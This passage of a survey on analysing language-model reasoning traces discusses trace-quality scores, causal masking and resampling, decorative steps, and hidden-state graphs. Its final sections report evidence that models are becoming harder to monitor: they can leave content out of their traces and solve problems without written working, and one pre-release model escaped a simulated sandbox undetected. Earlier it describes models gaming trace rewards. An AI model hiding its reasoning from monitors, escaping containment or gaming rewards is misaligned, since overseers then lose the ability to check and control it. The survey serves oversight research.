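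In a second experiment, Kim and Yang compared answers from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with GPT-4.1 choosing the better one. GPT-4.1 chose the answer with the higher TRACE score 64.4% of the time in mathematics, 55.8% in coding and 50.0% in creative writing. In mathematics, though, trace length predicted its choices almost as well. GPT-4.1 chose the answer with the longer trace only 36.8% of the time, so always picking the answer with the shorter trace would have matched about 63% of its choices.

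In the third experiment, Kim and Yang used the TRACE score as a reward when training a small DeepSeek model on GSM8K problems. Rewarding correct answers and longer traces raised the model's accuracy on the test problems from 74.8% to 77.9%, and adding the TRACE score to the reward raised it to 84.7%. On a set of science questions that the model had not trained on, the improvement was smaller, from 57.9% to 59.9%.

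When the score was the only reward, the model's traces shrank to a claim and a little evidence. When a reward for length was added, the model wrote well-organised text that had little to do with the question. Only a reward for the correct answer prevented this. The experiment doesn't show that Toulmin's categories caused the improvement, because in the comparison run only length distinguished between equally correct attempts. A different measure of quality might have helped just as much.

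There is also some tension with Lee and colleagues' findings. Both studies suggest that doubt often accompanies errors, so a score that penalizes hesitation should predict wrong answers to some extent. Using that score as a reward, though, rewards a model for leaving doubts out of its traces. In the run where it was the only reward, the traces contained no hedging. If training removed the doubts but not the errors, a monitor would lose one of its better clues to which steps are wrong.

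### Comparing traces that are both correct

*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated the quality of the reasoning from the correctness of the answer by comparing only traces that had reached the right answer to the same question. It judged them on four points: whether the overall structure is coherent, whether it avoids unnecessary branches and rechecks, whether individual steps are sound, and whether those steps are free of repetition.

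A language model first turns each trace into a directed acyclic graph by choosing which earlier steps each step continues from. The program then prepares a summary of every part of the graph, for judging the overall structure, and an extract of the text along the main path to the answer, for judging individual steps. For the invented trace, the extract would probably leave out the wrong total. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, compares the two traces several times in both orders, and the researchers keep only consistent preferences.

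This produced about 103,000 pairs, which they used to train a smaller model to give any trace a score. In the Bradley–Terry model they used, the probability that trace $a$ is better than trace $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}},$$

where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the scores. A lead of 2 points, for example, corresponds to a probability of 88%.

On about 1,500 new pairs, the trained model agreed with the graph-based preferences 88.6% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2, comparing the raw text without a graph, agreed 78.6% of the time. Its agreement was lower mainly because it declared many ties. Two existing step-scoring models agreed 62.5% and 46.3% of the time. The test favors the trained model, which learned from preferences that the same procedure had produced.

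Using trace scores to select answers gives a more independent test. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B answer each 2024 AIME question sixteen times and kept the answer whose trace scored highest. Accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 44.7% for a single attempt, although the scoring model had never trained on a wrong answer. Traces without unnecessary steps tend to score higher, so some of the gain may come from choosing shorter traces.

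They also used the score in training, with the reward

$$r = r_v\,(1 - \alpha + \alpha\,\sigma(r_t)),$$

where $r_v$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $r_t$ is the score of the trace, and $\sigma$ squeezes that score into the range from 0 to 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, a right answer earns between 0.8 and 1 depending on the reasoning, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Kim and Yang's reward also puts every right answer above every wrong one, but it still pays more for a well-organised wrong answer than for a badly organised one.

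The extra reward raised a Llama model's average accuracy from 27.9% to 31.8% on science and general reasoning and from 20.4% to 24.2% on mathematics, compared with training on correct answers alone. Two Qwen models improved by 2.0 to 3.2 percentage points. These gains are smaller than the one Kim and Yang reported on GSM8K, but they cover ten benchmarks and three models.

Training only on correct traces may discourage useful checks. When two traces both reach the right answer, the one with fewer checks can look better organised, even if the extra checks would have caught a mistake on another question. Zhang and colleagues penalise only redundant checks, but a judge may find it hard to tell a redundant check from a useful one that happened to find nothing. Lee and colleagues counted corrections across models, and doing the same before and after training would show whether the reward discourages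 local verification.

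## Whether the structure of the text matches what the model computes

The link from step 2 of the invented trace ("17 × 20 = 340") to step 6 ("So the total is 408") could mean three different things:

- **Presented:** the text offers step 2 as a reason for step 6, which the word "so" signals.
- **Logical:** step 2 really does support step 6, because 340 is one of the two numbers that add up to 408.
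- **Causal:** step 2 changed what the model wrote in step 6. Without it, the model would have been less likely to write 408.

A reader can judge presented and logical links from the text, but finding a causal link requires an experiment on the model. The three kinds of link often occur together, but they don't have to. The step about Pauling and vitamin C presents the Nobel Prize as a reason, although the prize gives little logical support. A model that can multiply 17 by 24 without writing anything down might write 408 whatever step 2 says, in which case the link between step 2 and the answer would be logical but not causal.

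*ReasoningFlow* and the other text-based schemes record links that the text presents or that hold logically between its statements. Researchers call a trace faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer, and a well-argued trace can be unfaithful.

### Measuring influence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence in a trace influenced what came later. Most of their experiments used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. GPT-4o sorted the sentences into eight categories.

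| Category | Example | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Problem setup | We need 17 × 24. | 2.4% |
| Plan generation | Let me split 24 into 20 and 4. | 15.5% |
| Fact retrieval | a(b + c) = ab + ac. | 20.1% |
| Active computation | 17 × 20 = 340. | 32.7% |
| Uncertainty management | Wait, I made a mistake earlier. | 14.0% |
| Result consolidation | So the two products are 340 and 68. | – |
| Self-checking | Let me verify: 408 ÷ 17 = 24. Correct. | – |
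| Final answer emission | The answer is 408. | 0.7% |

Result consolidation and self-checking make up nearly all the rest.

One of their methods is masking. The researchers hide a sentence from the model, leave the later text unchanged, and record how far the model's probabilities for that later text shift. As Lee and colleagues define the score, the influence of step $i$ on step $j$ is

$$\text{score}(i \to j) = \frac{1}{|s_j|}\sum_{t \in s_j} \log \text{KL}\left(p_t \,\|\, p_t^{(-i)}\right),$$

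where $p_t$ is the model's normal set of probabilities for token $t$ of step $j$, and $p_t^{(-i)}$ is the set it produces when step $i$ is hidden. Suppose the model normally gives "408" in step 6 a probability of 95%, and treat everything else it might write as a single alternative. If hiding step 2 lowers the probability to 60%, the KL divergence is 0.33. If hiding it lowers the probability only to 94%, the divergence is about 0.001.

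In a second method, resampling, the model writes a new sentence in place of the original and continues to a final answer, so it doesn't have to read a text with a gap in it. The researchers repeat this 100 times, keep the runs in which the new sentence differs in meaning from the original, and compare their answers with those the model reaches when the original stays.

Plans and expressions of uncertainty influenced the answer most by this measure. Calculations and recalled facts influenced it less, although they make up more than half of the sentences. A plausible reason is that a new plan can change the model's approach, while the model can do a skipped calculation later.

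The researchers also looked at attention heads, the components that determine which earlier text a model draws on. Some heads concentrate on a few sentences, again mostly plans and expressions of uncertainty, but also self-checks. Disabling 512 of the model's 1,920 heads lowered its accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7% when the researchers picked these heads, and to 37.3% when they picked mostly other heads at random. These heads therefore seem to matter more than most, but the difference was clear only after the researchers disabled over a quarter of all heads.

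In one trace, masking recovered a structure much like the one a reader would draw. The question was how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has in binary. The model first proposed 20, then calculated 19 by a different method, identified the conflict, and explained that leading zeros don't count. Masking linked the decision to recheck the first answer to the discovery of the conflict, and linked both to the explanation.

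Other causal links have no counterpart in a text-level graph. In a problem about page numbers, the model added up the 4s and got 187, then later decided to recount some of them. Resampling showed that this total made the sentence about recounting 22 percentage points less likely. An annotator would probably draw a "verify" link from the total to the recount, because the recount checks the total, but *ReasoningFlow* has no relation for one sentence making another less likely.

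### Masking scores and annotated links

Lee and colleagues tested whether masking scores could predict the links in their graphs. They used traces from QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B on AIME and science questions, because larger models didn't fit on their hardware. They compared the scores with two simple baselines, picking links at random and linking each step to the few steps just before it.

On QwQ-32B's AIME traces, the masking scores did better than chance but not significantly better than choosing the nearest steps. The other three combinations of model and question set gave the same result. The scores apparently reflected mostly the tendency of nearby steps to be related.

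Lee and colleagues conclude that the causal dependencies don't match the structure of the text. To support this, they inspected 30 pairs of steps that had extremely high masking scores but no link in the graph. Annotation errors explained 23.3% of the cases. In the other 76.7%, the steps had either no connection in the text or only an indirect one.

That is some evidence that the text misdescribes the computation, but indirect connections shouldn't count. In the invented trace, step 2 leads to step 8 only through step 6, so the graph has no direct link between steps 2 and 8. Masking step 2 could still affect step 8 without contradicting the graph. The researchers also inspected only high-scoring pairs with no link, so the check doesn't show why many annotated links had low scores.

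Alternatively, masking may be a noisy measure. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that it gives the model unnatural input. It can also miss a real influence when the same information appears elsewhere. If a trace states "17 × 20 = 340" twice, hiding either statement may change nothing, even though the model uses the number. Masking scores for pairs of sentences also correlated only weakly with resampling scores, at 0.20 on average and 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. If two measures of causal influence match this poorly, it isn't surprising that one of them also matches the text poorly.

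The annotation may also have favoured the nearest-steps rule. Lee and colleagues told the annotating model in its prompt that the source of a link is usually close by, and the model's links were far from perfect. A fairer test would compare pairs of steps that are equally far apart and use resampling as well as masking. Until someone does this, the result is a good reason not to treat a text-level link as causal, but weak evidence that models' traces are misleading.

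### Judging importance from the text

A different test asks whether a reader can tell which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define a step's importance as its advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

$$A(s, a) = Q(s, a) - V(s).$$

Here $V(s)$ is the probability that the model will reach its original answer if it continues from the text $s$, and $Q(s, a)$ is the same probability after step $a$ is added to $s$. Suppose the model would reach 408 in 60% of its continuations after step 4 of the invented trace, and in 97% after the correction in step 5. The advantage of step 5 is then 0.37.

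Du and colleagues estimated these probabilities from 50 continuations at every step. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability by more than 0.1. Only 1.8% of steps qualified in their main set of mathematics solutions, which came from a small Qwen model with its reasoning mode off. The share was even lower with reasoning on.

Steps that look alike can differ greatly in how they affect the model's chance of reaching the final answer. In one trace, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the chance did not change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of a point, the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

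Language models were poor at identifying consequential steps from the text alone. Training them on examples helped, but mainly for solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Among the 0.5% of steps that the stronger trained models rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong solutions but only 8% to 16% in right ones. Because the estimates were noisy, even a perfect judge would have scored only about 60% and 72%, respectively. The trained models may have done better on wrong solutions partly because of an easy clue, since the model that wrote the solution often seemed to make up a wrong answer in its last step.

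A step can be necessary even if its advantage is low. Du and colleagues give the example of a model evaluating a logical expression that it always gets right. A step that works out part of the expression has an advantage of zero, because the model would have written something equivalent anyway. But the step could still be logically necessary, and a false version of it might lead the model to a wrong answer. Advantage also depends on the model's ability, which isn't visible in the text, so the same sentence could have a high advantage for a weak model and a low one for a strong model.

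The measure is more informative when something outside the reasoning determines the answer. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 anecdotes in which most people thought the narrator had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its traces contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt suggested that the narrator was not in the wrong, the model agreed 95% of the time, and only 15% of its traces contained a consequential step. A graph built from the text of such a trace could show a complete argument for the verdict even though the hint had determined it.

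The model's internal state may contain information about a step's importance that the text lacks. *Does the Model Know Which Steps Matter?* reports that small classifiers that take this state as input can reliably identify important steps. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) argue that interpreting a model's reasoning requires resampling, since each trace is only one of many the model could have written.

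### Decorative steps

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, call a step decorative if it looks like reasoning but has almost no effect on the answer. They test a step by slightly changing the numbers in it, asking the model for an immediate answer, and measuring the probability of the answer it gave after the full trace. They do this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. The True Thinking Score averages the two effects:

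$$\text{TTS}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{changed}}|\right),$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference in probability between the original step and the altered one.

Step 7 of the invented trace, which checks the total, shows why both conditions matter. With steps 1 to 6 intact, the model might give 408 a probability of 0.97 after the original check and 0.95 after an altered one, a difference of 0.02. With errors in the earlier steps, the probabilities might be 0.60 and 0.10, a difference of 0.50. The score, which averages the two differences, would be 0.26. Testing only the intact trace would miss how much the check can help when earlier steps contain errors.

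Even by this more generous measure, many steps had very little effect. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less. On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, as were about 35% from Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% from Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. When a self-check was decorative, a model could write it correctly and still give a wrong answer based on the altered numbers in earlier steps.

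A test that deleted reasoning steps supports the measure. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the researchers removed the lower-scoring half of its steps, but its accuracy fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead. The researchers describe the method as approximate, and it covers mostly mathematics.

These percentages need not conflict with Du and colleagues' finding that fewer than 2% of steps are consequential, because the thresholds and experiments are very different. Altering a number forces the model to deal with an error, while resampling lets it write another correct step. A routine calculation can therefore have a high True Thinking Score and an advantage of zero.

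Decorative steps also differ from the unused errors that Lee and colleagues found, which have no path to an answer in the text. A decorative step may have a clear path to an answer and still not affect it.

### Structure inside the model

A model's computation may have structure even when the causal links between its written steps are weak. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, looked for graphs in a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They used logic problems with known proofs, as well as mathematics and programming problems. For each statement in a proof, they gave the model the problem's facts and rules, followed by that one statement. Simple classifiers then predicted from the hidden states how deep the statement lay in the proof, how far it was from other statements, and which ones it directly depended on.

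The classifiers recovered much of the graph, most accurately from the model's middle layers. They did much worse without the facts and rules, so they weren't relying only on the wording of each statement. As the model wrote its own solution, the graph became easier to recover if the final answer was right, but hardly any easier if it was wrong.

To test whether this structure affects the answer, the researchers nudged the hidden states towards the correct graph partway through a solution. They used 121 problems that a small Qwen model had got wrong, with three attempts at each. Without the nudge, 47 of the 363 attempts succeeded. One nudge raised this to 63 and three raised it to 73, while results on problems the model had got right barely changed. This suggests that the structure plays a part in the reasoning. However, the researchers tuned the strength of the nudges, so the gain might be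 smaller on new problems.

The correct graph in these experiments comes from the problem's proof or worked solution, not from the model's trace. Zhong and colleagues therefore show that the hidden states reflect the logical structure of the problem, but not that they match the structure of the trace. Hidden states can differ from the written text. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) cites an experiment by Mehrafarin and colleagues in which the hidden states of a trace could yield the correct answer even though the trace ended in a wrong one.

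### Reasoning that outsiders can't read

All these methods need access that outsiders often don't have. Masking and classifiers require the model's internals, and resampling requires the ability to restart a trace from any point. Henselmans and colleagues found in their study of moral dilemmas that most developers of proprietary models hide the full trace or provide only a summary. A graph of a summary can't show which steps the summary omits.

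Even the full trace may be getting less informative. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

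One of these properties is the need to write reasoning down. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, without written working, problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. For any problem within that range, a model could write a trace it didn't need. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern on a smaller scale. Solutions to the hardest problems almost always had at least one consequential step, while solutions to easier ones often had none.

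Models are also getting better at controlling what they write. When AISI told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning, recent models succeeded more often than earlier ones, but still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they don't show how often models do this on their own. OpenAI found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase this kind of control. If a model left a line of reasoning out of its trace, the graph built from that trace could still be well connected and would not show that anything was missing.

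### What a graph of the text is still good for

For some purposes, it doesn't matter how the model reached its answer. Whether a proof is valid depends on the logical links on the page, even if the model found the proof in some other way. The same is true of a recommendation that someone intends to follow for the reasons given. In either case, a text-level graph can help a reader find a missing premise or an unsupported claim.

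A graph can also help researchers decide where to look for causal links. Resampling every step of a 455-step trace 50 times would take 22,750 continuations, so a researcher might test only the steps on the path to the answer, along with the plans and corrections. Du and colleagues' results suggest that this selection would miss many consequential steps in correct solutions. The researcher should therefore also test a random sample of the remaining steps to estimate how many consequential ones the selection missed.

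The text is still worth reading for monitoring because the alternatives have problems too. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a model can do, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped undetected in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor saw only the model's actions, so the test doesn't show whether reading the trace would have helped. If a trace contains a plan to escape, a graph could help a monitor find the steps that carry it out, but a graph without such a plan is much weaker evidence that the model didn't have one.
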